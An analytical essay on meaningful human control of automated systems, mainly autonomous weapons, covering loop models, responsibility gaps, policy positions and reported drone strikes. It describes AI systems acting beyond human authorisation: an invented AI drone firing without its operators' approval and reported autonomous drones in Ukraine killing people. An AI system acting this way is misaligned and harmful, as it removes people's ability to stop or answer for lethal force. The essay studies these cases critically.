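# Meaningful human control of AI systems: what it requires, and why giving people some of the steps is not enough

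## What meaningful human control means and why it is demanded

Meaningful human control is the principle that people should actually govern what an automated system does, not merely have some part in its operation. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners began using it in 2013 for a threshold below which human involvement in an attack would not count. It is now common in the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI), where writers apply it to self-driving cars, diagnostic software, welfare decisions and AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little instruction. No definition is generally accepted, but broadly, human control is meaningful when it is strong and informed enough to serve the purposes for which people demand it. Much of the disagreement is about what those purposes are and what it takes to serve them.

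### Origin and spread of the term

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, written with a clinic at Harvard Law School, called for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The following March, a British minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. Article 36, a British organisation that helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, thought this promise was too vague to be of much use. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. According to the note, letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be only a "small technical step" and could be lawful. The promise and the note need not conflict, because a person sets some parameters for even the most autonomous mission. "Human control" without a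 qualifier therefore ruled out very little. Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks and outlined the information, human action and accountability this would require.

Later that year, Article 36 gave delegates to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons an example that others have repeated ever since. Its memorandum, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), described a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else about the situation. This person has no control over the attacks despite taking part in each one. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, derived the whole demand for meaningful human control from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that pressing a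 button without understanding does not amount to control. They used "meaningful" mainly to signal that the concept still needed a definition, which governments and others would have to work out together.

That openness helped the term spread. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) recounts that it was central to the UN talks on autonomous weapons by 2014. Those talks continued into 2026, and the term passed from them into work on driving, medicine and the courts. The openness also let people use the term to mean different things. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, observed that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Some then took the phrase to mean control over weapon systems as such, and others took it to mean control over their critical functions, which are identifying, selecting and engaging a target. These demands differ, because a commander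 may control where and when a weapon operates and still have no say over which vehicle it hits.

### Loops and pipelines

Officials and engineers usually describe humans as in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With humans out of the loop, the system acts without any human input. Human Rights Watch used these three classes for weapons in 2012, but it counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was very limited.

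In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the US Defense Department should give up the picture of a loop altogether. DiNapoli objects that whether a person is in the loop or on it depends on where one draws the loop. For example, a driver might hold the wheel while using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the traffic ahead. That driver is in the loop if the process in question is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is regulating speed and distance. Drawing the loop is harder with AI agents, because they take initiative and change their approach as circumstances change, so there is often no obvious single decision to draw it around.

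DiNapoli's other, deeper objection is that being "in the loop" sets no standard for the quality of the involvement, so a person asleep at the switch is as much in the loop as a person wide awake. The US Army's C-RAM system, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, detects and tracks them automatically, and an operator then certifies the target. The operator has so little time that a former crew member described the task as reaching the limits of human reaction. The operator counts as a human in the loop whether or not they exercise any judgement.

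The idea of a loop also suits a single decision better than a long process. Much automated work is a pipeline, a series of steps in which each step uses the output of the one before. A step is fully automated if it produces its output and passes it on without any human judgement on the individual case. People may have designed the step, chosen its data and tested it for months, but nobody looks at the particular claimant or target. In a mixed pipeline, people perform some of the steps and machines perform the others. Most systems that organisations advertise as having a human in the loop are mixed pipelines, with a person at one point and a lot of automation before and after.

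### The responsibility gap

One reason for wanting human control, older than the phrase "meaningful human control", is to ensure that someone can fairly be held responsible when a machine causes harm. By moral and legal custom, a machine's maker or operator answers for what it does. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines upset this custom. On this view, we can hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they were able to predict it, and a learning machine can come to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could in principle have predicted. Society must then either do without such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, in which someone suffers harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible.

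Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. Suppose an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a human soldier did it. The designers, who built the machine to make its own choices, are poor candidates for blame, and so is the officer who sent it out. Sparrow allows that we could still hold the officer responsible, but then we would sometimes be blaming officers for "actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). Punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow held that someone must be answerable for killing in war, and concluded that armies must not use such weapons.

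Both arguments assume that responsibility depends on control or foresight, but the law does not always require either. Under strict liability, an owner pays for damage even without being at fault. That may be enough for a dented car, but it does not establish guilt, which a war crimes trial requires, so Sparrow's case survives the objection better than a general claim about liability would. Meaningful human control seems the natural remedy, because a person who really controlled the machine can answer for what it did. But an organisation can also obtain a person to blame without giving anyone control. Madeleine Elish, a researcher whose work DiNapoli draws on, calls the result a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

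### Five purposes, and a ship that served one of them

Responsibility is only one reason people want human control. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic distinguishes five purposes and argues that each requires its own design.

The most obvious reasons to demand human control are safety and precision. If those are the aim, experiments should determine whether the person should be the final decider, a supervisor, or only the one who chooses when to deploy the system. Responsibility and accountability leave more freedom in choosing the person's role. An organisation could assign responsibility almost arbitrarily as long as it did so clearly, and accountability, in the narrow sense of knowing why the system chose A over B, may sometimes need only a technical explanation. Morality and dignity leave less freedom, because if it is an affront to die by a machine's decision, a human has to make the final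 decision even where the machine would make fewer mistakes.

Davidovic's fourth purpose, democratic engagement and consent, concerns the people affected by a system's decisions. A prisoner whose parole depends on a risk score needs to understand the score well enough to challenge it. The last purpose is institutional stability, for which the appearance of control may be enough. A back-up driver, for example, might reassure pedestrians without making a driverless car any safer. Davidovic does not say that this is a good reason to demand control. It fits badly with the other purposes, because a person who only has to be visible is close to what Article 36 objected to.

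The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price give a longer list of nine roles for people in automated decisions, including slowing a process down and, as a "warm body", preserving a job. DiNapoli notes that all of these people are equally in the loop.

The collision of the USS *John S. McCain* shows that human control can serve one of these purposes while failing another. On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer, with a full crew at its controls, turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore. Ten sailors died and 48 others were injured. A Navy investigation blamed the crew for complacency, over-confidence and failure to follow procedure, and the Navy later charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer with dereliction of duty. The National Transportation Safety Board also examined the equipment. The ship's new touch-screen system for steering and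 thrust was running in a back-up mode that let other stations take over the steering unilaterally, and control had accidentally passed from the helm to the station beside it. In the minutes before the crash the crew did not understand who was steering. The Board found that the system's design had made such errors more likely.

The sailors had formal authority over a steering system that they could not follow. As a result, having them at the controls provided someone to charge but failed as a means of safety. The accountability was also uneven, since according to the reporting that DiNapoli cites, nobody who developed or introduced the technology had faced any known consequences. The steering system was not AI in the present sense, but the same analysis would apply if it had been.

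### Who controls what

A clear purpose doesn't settle which people should control which part of a system. Scott Robbins, another philosopher, analyzes the phrase "meaningful human control" word by word to collect the ways people can lack control, rather than to find its one true meaning.

"Meaningful" may describe the human, which rules out a child supervising a self-driving car or a layman checking software that reads X-rays. More often it describes the control, which rules out control that people hold in name only. Drivers who get a signal to take over from an automated car need on average 8 to 15 seconds to grasp the situation, which is far too long in an emergency. People can also lack the knowledge they need for control. When an algorithm flagged the architect Eyal Weizman as a security threat and he lost his permission to enter the United States, the official handling his case could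 not tell him why. Robbins's third reading is that people should keep control over meaningful things, such as judgements of what is good or beautiful, and not hand these to a system whose criteria nobody can inspect.

"Human" may refer to the designer, the operator, the government or the person about whom the system decides. Cyclists, for example, lose some control when a car has no driver to make eye contact with, even if they have never operated a driverless car. The word can also describe a kind of control, in which case a machine could count as exercising human control if it responded to human moral reasons. One influential theory develops this idea and calls it tracking.

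"Control" may be over a system's outputs, its inputs, its training data, the settings in which its use is allowed, or people's idea of a good life. Robbins mentions software for detecting skin cancer. Of the 2,436 training images with a recorded skin colour, only ten showed darker skin. A doctor can overrule the software at any time, but only one who knows about this gap has a reason to discount its result for a dark-skinned patient. The weapons debate has mostly dealt with an operator's effective control over outputs, and arguments that hold there may not hold for other kinds of control.

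### Control, oversight and goals

Policy documents often use "control" and "oversight" as if they were the same. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes them. Control, such as a dose limit built into an infusion pump, acts before or during a system's operation and aims to prevent failures through technical or organisational means. Oversight, such as an appeal against an automated decision, either belongs to governance and policy or comes after the event, and it works largely through detection, repair and incentives. The two are not interchangeable, because oversight can prevent harm only through some form of control. For example, an alarm that reports an anomaly helps if the person who hears it can stop the machine.

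The line between control and oversight is unclear for a person who watches a system in real time. Manheim and Homewood class this as active oversight, although the watcher acts during operation and may step in. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, uses "human oversight" for this person's role in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Manheim and Homewood concede that the classification depends largely on where management draws the system's boundary. A production line followed by a human quality check may be an automated system with oversight attached, or one larger system with a human in the loop. The choice determines what people will test and document. In their view, if the human in the loop is there only to approve what a computer has already settled, the approval is a veneer on an automated process.

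Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, begin from a different place. On their definition, to be in control is to be able to set goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a desired state of the world or a non-empty set of such states. The definition comes with conditions:

- The goal must be plausibly attainable, which excludes travel faster than light.
- Success must be reliable and not a matter of luck, so nobody controls a lottery by winning it.
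- The outcome must not be a foregone conclusion. Humanity does not control the sunrise, however much it wants one.

Whoever sets the goals, whether a person or an organisation, must also be able to revise them. They need a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbances arise, called requisite variety in cybernetics. The goals of the parts must also agree well enough with those of the whole.

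This makes control a question about the people rather than the machine. People can lose control without any machine gaining it, as when large amounts of fabricated evidence overwhelm a court. Nor do they have to direct every action of the machine to keep control of what they care about. Control is also relative to a particular person or group and to a particular level of goals. A ministry may be achieving its goals while the citizens subject to its software have lost control of their own affairs. The definition's weakness is that the meanings of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on the context and on whoever sets the goals, so two observers can apply it to the same office and disagree.

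### A benefits-fraud process

Among their examples of misaligned goals, Chin and colleagues mention AI that wrongly flagged benefits applicants in the Netherlands for fraud. An invented office of a similar kind brings the difficulties together. It handles suspected fraud in six steps:

1. A machine gathers records on each claimant.
2. A machine flags the cases that look like fraud.
3. A machine writes a summary of each flagged case.
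4. A machine proposes a sanction.
5. An official approves the proposal or refuses it.
6. A machine stops the payment.

This is a mixed pipeline with five fully automated steps and one human one. The official is in the loop when payments are stopped, because no payment stops without approval, but no human is involved in choosing whom to suspect. The official never reviews the claimants the machine passed over, and knows the others only through a machine-written summary. Suppose an employer has reported a woman's wages twice. The official can catch the error if the summary shows that her records conflict with what she declared. If the summary gives only a total, the official may read it carefully, approve in good faith and cut off a lawful payment. She can appeal, but only after the money has stopped.

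The EDPS warns against assuming that a process is non-automated whenever a human makes the final decision, since a recommendation already contains a series of earlier selections and inferences. Its example is a tool that Durham Constabulary in England introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of quasi-automation, because officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. In the benefits office, too, a high approval rate could mean that the flags are accurate or that the official has stopped checking them. The official can still refuse a flag and let the payment continue, but that power alone doesn't settle whether the process is under human control.

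## Whether a human must decide at the moment of action or may decide in advance

In the benefits office, an official decides just before a machine stops the payment. Supporters of case-by-case judgement think this step is necessary, because a person must judge each grave decision, or each use of force, on its own facts. Supporters of advance judgement think people can also control a machine by deciding in advance what it may do, where and for how long. A ministry could decide which discrepancies justify stopping a payment, test its software on old cases and then let it run without the official. Writers on autonomous weapons have developed both positions in the most detail, because a weapon may strike long after its launch and nobody can reverse what it does.

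### A person for each attack

Article 36's 2013 demand for control over individual attacks had three elements. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of AI and international law, restates them in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute:

- Information: the operator and the planners know the context of the target area, why the system suggests a specific object as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there both at once and in the longer term.
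- Action: a human operator has to do something positive to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

The elements are meant to work together. The person in Article 36's fire-button example takes a positive action but has no information. An analyst who knows the target thoroughly but has no say over the attack has the opposite problem.

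Trabucco objects to each element. The law of armed conflict already obliges attackers to gather this information, Trabucco argues, so the demand adds nothing new. A required positive action amounts to control, but it gives up the speed that makes an autonomous weapon worth having. Accountability comes after the attack and, on this view, has no effect on how the weapon behaves. These objections are weaker than they seem. A condition can be necessary for control even if the law already contains it, and supporters of case-by-case judgement know that it is slower. A commander who expects to answer for an attack also has a reason to plan it more carefully, so accountability can affect what the weapon does.

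Amoroso and Tamburrini argue more fully for case-by-case judgement in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), which they wrote for a committee of academics who campaign for robot arms control. They start from three objections to letting machines select and engage targets, and derive from each a job that a human must do.

Their first argument rests on the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take all feasible precautions. Building a machine that does this as well as a competent and conscientious soldier would require solving deep research problems. Learning systems also make strange mistakes that a person would easily notice. A human is therefore needed as a fail-safe to keep a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians.

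The second argument extends the worry about a responsibility gap. A conviction for a war crime requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. After an unlawful strike by an autonomous weapon, the commander, the manufacturer, the programmers and the lawyers who reviewed the weapon could each argue that their role was limited and that nobody could have predicted what the machine would do. Human control therefore has to secure the legal conditions for holding someone responsible.

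The third argument concerns dignity. If a machine decides whom to attack, the person under attack cannot appeal to the shared humanity of anyone on the other side. A moral agent must therefore make decisions about the lives, bodies and property of soldiers as well as civilians.

Better recognition software would weaken the first argument the most, because Amoroso and Tamburrini based their case for a fail-safe on what such software could do in 2019. It would not affect the argument from dignity, which doesn't depend on how often the machine is wrong.

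### How much control, and where

Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and attach conditions to the lower levels. They don't require a human to pull the trigger in every case.

| Level | The machine | The person | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Carries out the attack | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
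| L2 | Offers several targets | Chooses among them | By default |
| L3 | Selects a target | Has to approve before the attack | Planned attacks on known targets, and places without civilians |
| L4 | Selects and attacks | Watches and can call the attack off | Purely defensive systems |
| L5 | Selects and attacks under goals set beforehand | Does nothing after activation | Nowhere, with one narrow qualification |

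States would have to agree on the exceptions as "if-then" rules, based on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Capabilities that make a weapon harder to predict, such as swarming, learned decision-making and loitering (circling in wait for a target), count in favour of L1 or L2. At every level, operators need training against blind trust in the machine, and the machine has to present its data and reasons in a form they can understand.

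The exception for defensive systems covers Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx, which shoot down incoming rockets and shells. Without it, a rule of case-by-case approval would ban weapons whose lawfulness hardly anyone had disputed. But Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that some of these systems must react faster than a person can follow. A human veto over those systems offers little protection, because nobody has time to use it. The exception is tolerable mostly because a rocket in flight has no civilians in it and people chose that kind of target in advance. The exception therefore allows some decisions to be made in advance.

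The British Brimstone missile is a harder case. In one mode it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that the operator has drawn. Amoroso and Tamburrini find a missing link here, because the operator chooses only the box and the missile selects the tank within it. They call the case borderline because Brimstone cannot loiter, so an operator who fired without being convinced that the box contained valid targets would waste the missile. They judge differently when an operator fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks and the missiles only divide those tanks among themselves, because the operator has already chosen what to attack.

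An earlier version of the Brimstone missile worked only in the autonomous mode, which the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not permit. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that would let a person select the target with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that even the users of such weapons doubt whether offensive autonomy is acceptable. That conclusion is fair for Afghanistan, but militaries write rules of engagement for a particular campaign, so the episode is weaker evidence of doubts about using such weapons against a tank column in an empty desert.

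### The position of the Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the laws of war, does not ask for a person to decide on every strike. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a person supervising. The ICRC is concerned that armed forces are loosening these limits just as swarms and AI targeting arrive.

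In an August paper, the ICRC (2026) wrote that it aims to prevent the use of only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, not to ban them all. It supports a "two-tier" treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that the ICRC and the United Nations want to prohibit both weapons whose operator cannot predict the outcome of using force and weapons that deliberately target human beings. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes to allow the remaining weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as warships but not necessarily lorries.

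The ICRC's leadership has publicly stressed the ban on targeting people. In a joint appeal that Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line". In November, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force, and Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. In an earlier submission to the UN, however, the ICRC wanted the principle of meaningful human control to guide how states draft and interpret the rules even if a treaty leaves out the phrase and does not make it a separate duty.

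The ICRC therefore agrees in part with both camps. It wants a human to choose when the target is a person, but it would accept a machine's choice, within limits that people have set, when the target is a radar. However, it rejected the more general claim that planning is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote a 2019 ICRC statement that control "in the wider loop" does not adequately capture what the law requires.

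### Judgement spread over design and planning

The Dutch government used the term "wider loop" for the control that commanders exercise while planning an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite Merel Ekelhof for it, among others. Her 2018 study examines human control in military targeting. Ekelhof's starting point is that armed forces rarely leave an attack to the person who releases the weapon. Some people set the objective, others find and check the targets, and others choose the weapon and the time. Most of the judgement that the law requires should take place before the launch. Someone who looks for human control only at the last step will miss most of it, and may credit the person at that step with more control than they have.

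Amoroso and Tamburrini accept part of this. In deliberate targeting, planners know in advance that a target exists and roughly where it is. A person has already made the choice, and somebody need only confirm that nothing relevant has changed. In dynamic targeting, the weapon looks for targets of opportunity that no planner has seen. The state still owes civilians a duty of care after the launch, but it has left itself no way to act on it. The longer a weapon loiters, the more the conditions that justified its launch may change.

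Trabucco also wants to look beyond the last step, and uses an invented case to show why. An AI-enabled Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place, calculates that they will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests its operators' approval for a strike. With one second left, while the operators are still deliberating, the drone fires without their approval and kills six noncombatants. Everyone then asks whether the operator had meaningful human control. Trabucco thinks this is the wrong question because it leaves out the developers who built the system and the planner who brought it into that area and authorised it to strike in remote places.

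In Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, Trabucco describes human control as a series of judgements made throughout a weapon's life by developers, commanders and operators. Developers choose the learning method, the training data and what the operator's screen shows. Unrepresentative data can make a weapon systematically misidentify targets, and no decision at the moment of attack will correct the data. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, and can confine it to an area, a period and a class of military objectives. Operators guide the system, observe it and terminate an engagement that is going wrong. They are the last safeguard, but in some ways they have the least control, because fatigue, overload and the machine's speed limit what they can do.

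On this account, control depends on people whom the idea of a human in the loop leaves out. An operator may react differently to a screen that shows a 95 per cent chance that the target is an enemy than to one that stresses the 5 per cent chance that it isn't. The designer who chooses between them can therefore influence a strike without knowing about the target.

Trabucco doesn't say how much embedded judgement is enough. In her Modern War Institute article, she asks whether a developer's choices could satisfy a requirement of meaningful human control, and leaves the question open. She also declines to say that all the stages together add up to such control. Her framework is useful to an investigator deciding whom to question about the Reaper's strike. But a government could point to careful work at every stage and still field a weapon that nobody can stop, and we could not tell from the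 framework alone whether that weapon was under control.

### Systems that extend a person's will

Wood (2026) argues that a weapon that selects and engages targets with no human able to intervene can still be under meaningful human control if it extends its user's will. This requires users to know the system well enough to foresee its effects, and to know how to narrow the range of possible outcomes.

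Wood borrows a distinction between two loops from Sean Welsh. In the policy loop, people define the rules that a weapon will follow. In the firing loop, the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks that people need to be in the policy loop. There they have several ways to tighten their control:

- They can limit the hardware. A weapon with one grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building.
- They can limit the place and the time, or have the weapon switch itself off an hour after launch.
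- They can limit the targets by choosing which sensors must agree, how confident the software must be, and which markings rule out a strike.

Suppose an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A competent user won't send it near a building site, but may send it at night to a place where only tanks are likely to be moving. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and launches a weapon that can do that, then the soldier meant to hit every armoured vehicle it hits. Wood compares a soldier whose weapon hits a bulldozer to someone who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing, when civilians may also be inside. The thrower controls the grenade, though not everything that follows, and is responsible for the risk.

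Wood's main argument against requiring case-by-case judgement is that the requirement would rule out too many weapons. Anti-tank mines, long-range artillery and fire-and-forget missiles all strike after the person who laid or fired them has given up direct control. Some munitions release many warheads, each with its own target, and no one can judge each of these as an individual attack. If control must be direct and simultaneous, none of these weapons is under control. Wood therefore regards the strict versions of the requirement as a "ban in disguise".

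The comparison is a good argument against a rule that a person must watch every weapon to the end. It is a weaker argument against Amoroso and Tamburrini, who allow exceptions and would not object to a shell fired at a position that someone has identified. A shell arrives within seconds or minutes and doesn't search for a target on the way. Mines do wait for their targets, and most states have renounced anti-personnel mines by treaty, even though the soldiers who lay mines do so deliberately and know exactly what they do. Wood can accept this, since a weapon can be under control and still be wrong to use.

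Wood contrasts weapons that extend the will with systems to which people offload it. The main example of the second kind is decision-support software that recommends targets for a person to approve. The person sees the recommendation first, and it frames everything they think afterwards. A person who simply defers to it has stopped acting as an agent, even if no strike can happen without their approval. On this analysis, a human in the loop can have less control than a soldier who launches an autonomous weapon after thinking hard about where it is going. The official in the benefits office, who approves sanctions from a machine-written summary, could easily be in that position. Wood adds that whether a particular system has this effect depends partly on design and training. Wood's distinction does not establish how often people actually defer, which has to be tested by experiment.

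Wood's argument applies only if the users act in good faith and the weapon does not keep learning in the field. Good faith is a reasonable assumption when the question is whether control is possible. But a treaty also has to deal with armies that cut corners, and it is hard to tell from outside whether an army set its limits carefully.

### What governments have signed up to

American policy is compatible with both views. Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It also requires that trained operators can readily understand the weapon, see its status, and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The directive uses the term "judgement" rather than Article 36's "control", and it doesn't specify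 when someone must exercise that judgement. In 2018 the United States told the UN's group of experts that no fixed level of judgement suits every context.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), by the researcher Gerald Mako, confirms that the requirement was still in place in August 2026. Mako writes that in current American practice, AI may help to detect, identify or rank targets, but a person makes the final decision to attack. The directive allows this practice but does not require it. Mako asks the Pentagon for a memorandum on when humans can be taken out of the loop, which would be unnecessary if they never could be.

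The UN group has moved in a similar direction and now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2026 Turkey objected to reading the group's text as requiring constant direct control. Few writers who favour case-by-case judgement ask for that. Amoroso and Tamburrini would let a machine select the target in a planned attack as long as a person approves it. The disagreement is over weapons that operate with no human involvement after launch.

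### The attack near Bakhmut

One such weapon may already have killed people. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told *New Scientist* about a test at the front two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew in what he called "Terminator mode" to an area near Chasiv Yar and attacked whatever they found. Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, quotes him as saying that everything "in this particular area will be dead". The drones sent back no video and had no link to anyone. The company then sent piloted drones, which found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

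The story depends on Kokhanovskyy's account, which Kyiv has not confirmed, and Ukrainian officials say that humans have the final call. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) notes that Ukraine's rules forbid full autonomy at the final stage of targeting and that Kokhanovskyy wants those rules changed. He also sells drones, so he has a commercial interest in the story. However, he was admitting to something that his country's rules appear to prohibit, which he seems unlikely to have invented. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) describes the mission as a one-off, and one academic concluded from this that keeping humans in the loop must have proved more effective.

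If the account is accurate, the people who launched the drones knew the area, that it lay at the front, and what the drones would do to anything they detected there. They did not know whom or what the drones would find. Niles and Tom's Hardware do not report the facts that a supporter of advance judgement would need: the size of the area, any limit on the search time, and whether anyone had checked for civilians first.

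Much could have changed after the launch. A soldier might have been wounded or tried to surrender, and the law protects soldiers in either case. Medics, civilians or Ukrainian troops might have entered the area. The people who launched the drones would not have seen any of this, and without a link to the drones, nobody could have stopped the attack before they struck or ran out of power.

By Article 36's criteria, the launch was a positive action and someone could answer for it, but no one knew why the software picked a particular soldier. Amoroso and Tamburrini would classify the drones as L5, a level they reject unless the area and time are so narrow that every choice of target is entirely and reliably traceable to a person. Nothing in Kokhanovskyy's account suggests limits that strict. If Brimstone's kill box is a borderline case, a group of drones that hunts for anything it can see is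 further from meeting that condition. The absence of civilians would not change this, because Amoroso and Tamburrini require human approval for strikes on people even in an empty desert, so that someone can check whether the target is already out of the fight. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting humans would cover the two soldiers, but not necessarily the truck.

Wood's account suggests, by contrast, that the launchers did have control. The attack resembles the example of grid square D-14, with a cruder instruction. "Everything" is a poor description of a lawful target, but it makes the outcome easy to foresee. The launchers wanted whatever was in the area destroyed, and the drones extended that will. If a family had been sheltering there, the launchers would have been guilty of an indiscriminate attack, but Wood would not say that they lacked control. A person who fires a rifle blindly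 into the air likewise controls the rifle while using it criminally.

This settles who is responsible, which is one of the main reasons for demanding human control, but it does little to address the others. If control can remain intact while the weapon kills the wrong people, it can't safeguard against those deaths. And if dying by a machine's choice is an affront, the two soldiers suffered it even if their deaths can be clearly traced to a launch. In Trabucco's terms, designers and commanders had exercised some judgement, but the operator's three functions of guiding, observing and terminating were all missing.

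### Which facts would change the verdict

Supporters of advance judgement give most weight to whether civilians are present. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people in the Ukrainian region of Zaporizhzhia. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It flew with no link to a person, failed to clear a building and exploded near civilians taking shelter. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) says investigators found an Nvidia computer module in the wreckage, with the object-recognition software still readable.

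Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators chose a category of target rather than a particular victim, which makes it hard to convict anyone under laws that require intent. Wood would reply that people chose to send an experimental weapon to a petrol station in an inhabited area, and that this was the wrong they did. Both can be right, since a court may need proof of more than a reckless launch. Considering only target selection also overlooks errors in flight. The drone hit a building on its way, which an operator with a video link might have prevented.

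How long the drones can search, and how large an area, would affect both sides' judgements. If a scout drone had just filmed a trench with only armed soldiers in it, and the attacking drones were limited to searching that trench for five minutes, the launcher would know nearly as much as an artillery crew does. Wood would be satisfied, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would have to consider whether their qualification applied. If the same drones could search a whole district for a week, the launcher's knowledge would be out of date before most of the strikes. Wood accepts that the precautions have to grow as the gap between release and impact grows, so at some point, which Wood doesn't specify, advance judgement should also rule the launch out. Anyone who relies on the argument from dignity would object equally to both launches.

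The ICRC would prohibit weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict, Wood excludes those that learn in the field, and Amoroso and Tamburrini count swarming and learned behaviour as reasons for closer control. But predictability counts in a weapon's favour only if the predictable result is also lawful. A drone that attacks everything is easier to predict than one that tries to tell soldiers from farmers. A supporter of advance judgement should therefore ask for a small error rate on tanks and for evidence of what the software does with a wounded man, a medic or a tractor.

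When people decide in advance, someone also has to check afterwards whether the limits held. Mako points out that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes a violation harder to prove and easier to deny. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that a treaty might require states to keep records of every engagement and hand them over when there is good reason for suspicion. At Bakhmut, the piloted drones could show two bodies and a truck, but not what the attacking drones had detected or whether either man had been trying to surrender.

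## Control as a system's responsiveness to human reasons

The dispute over advance judgement is mainly about when a person has to decide. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), philosophers at Delft University of Technology, instead set two necessary conditions for control, neither of which refers to a person being in the loop. Tracking requires that the system's behaviour depend on the right human reasons. Tracing requires that some person understand the system well enough to answer for it.

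### Guidance control

The account comes from the philosophy of free will. Compatibilists believe that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes, such as upbringing and brain chemistry. They therefore have to explain how a responsible act differs from, for example, one done under the influence of a powerful drug. In a 1998 book, John Fischer and Mark Ravizza answered that a responsible person has "guidance control", which depends on the mechanism, or process, that led the person to act.

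The mechanism has to respond to reasons, meaning that a person acting through it would recognise a strong reason to act differently, and act on it, in a broad enough range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble in the street may fully accept that they ought to help and still be unable to leave the house. Fear has made the mechanism unresponsive, which excuses them for not helping.

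The mechanism also has to be the person's own. People make it their own by seeing that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly react to them for those effects, and by basing both beliefs on evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen that method and is still responsible for the result. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons perfectly well, but those reasons come from someone else.

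Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, so the two conditions apply to the whole arrangement of people, software and rules.

### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it is "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This responsiveness must be demonstrable and verifiable, no matter how many layers of software separate a person from the final effect.

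The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you watch a Wimbledon final, see Federer serve for the match, switch off the television and conclude that he will win. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. Play later resumes and Federer does win. Your belief was true and reasonable, but it wasn't knowledge, because you would have believed the same thing if he had gone on to lose. For Nozick, a belief counts as knowledge only if it would also have followed the facts in other situations.

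Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to a military system that checks for children near a target:

- If children were present, the system would report them.
- If no children were present, the system would not report any.

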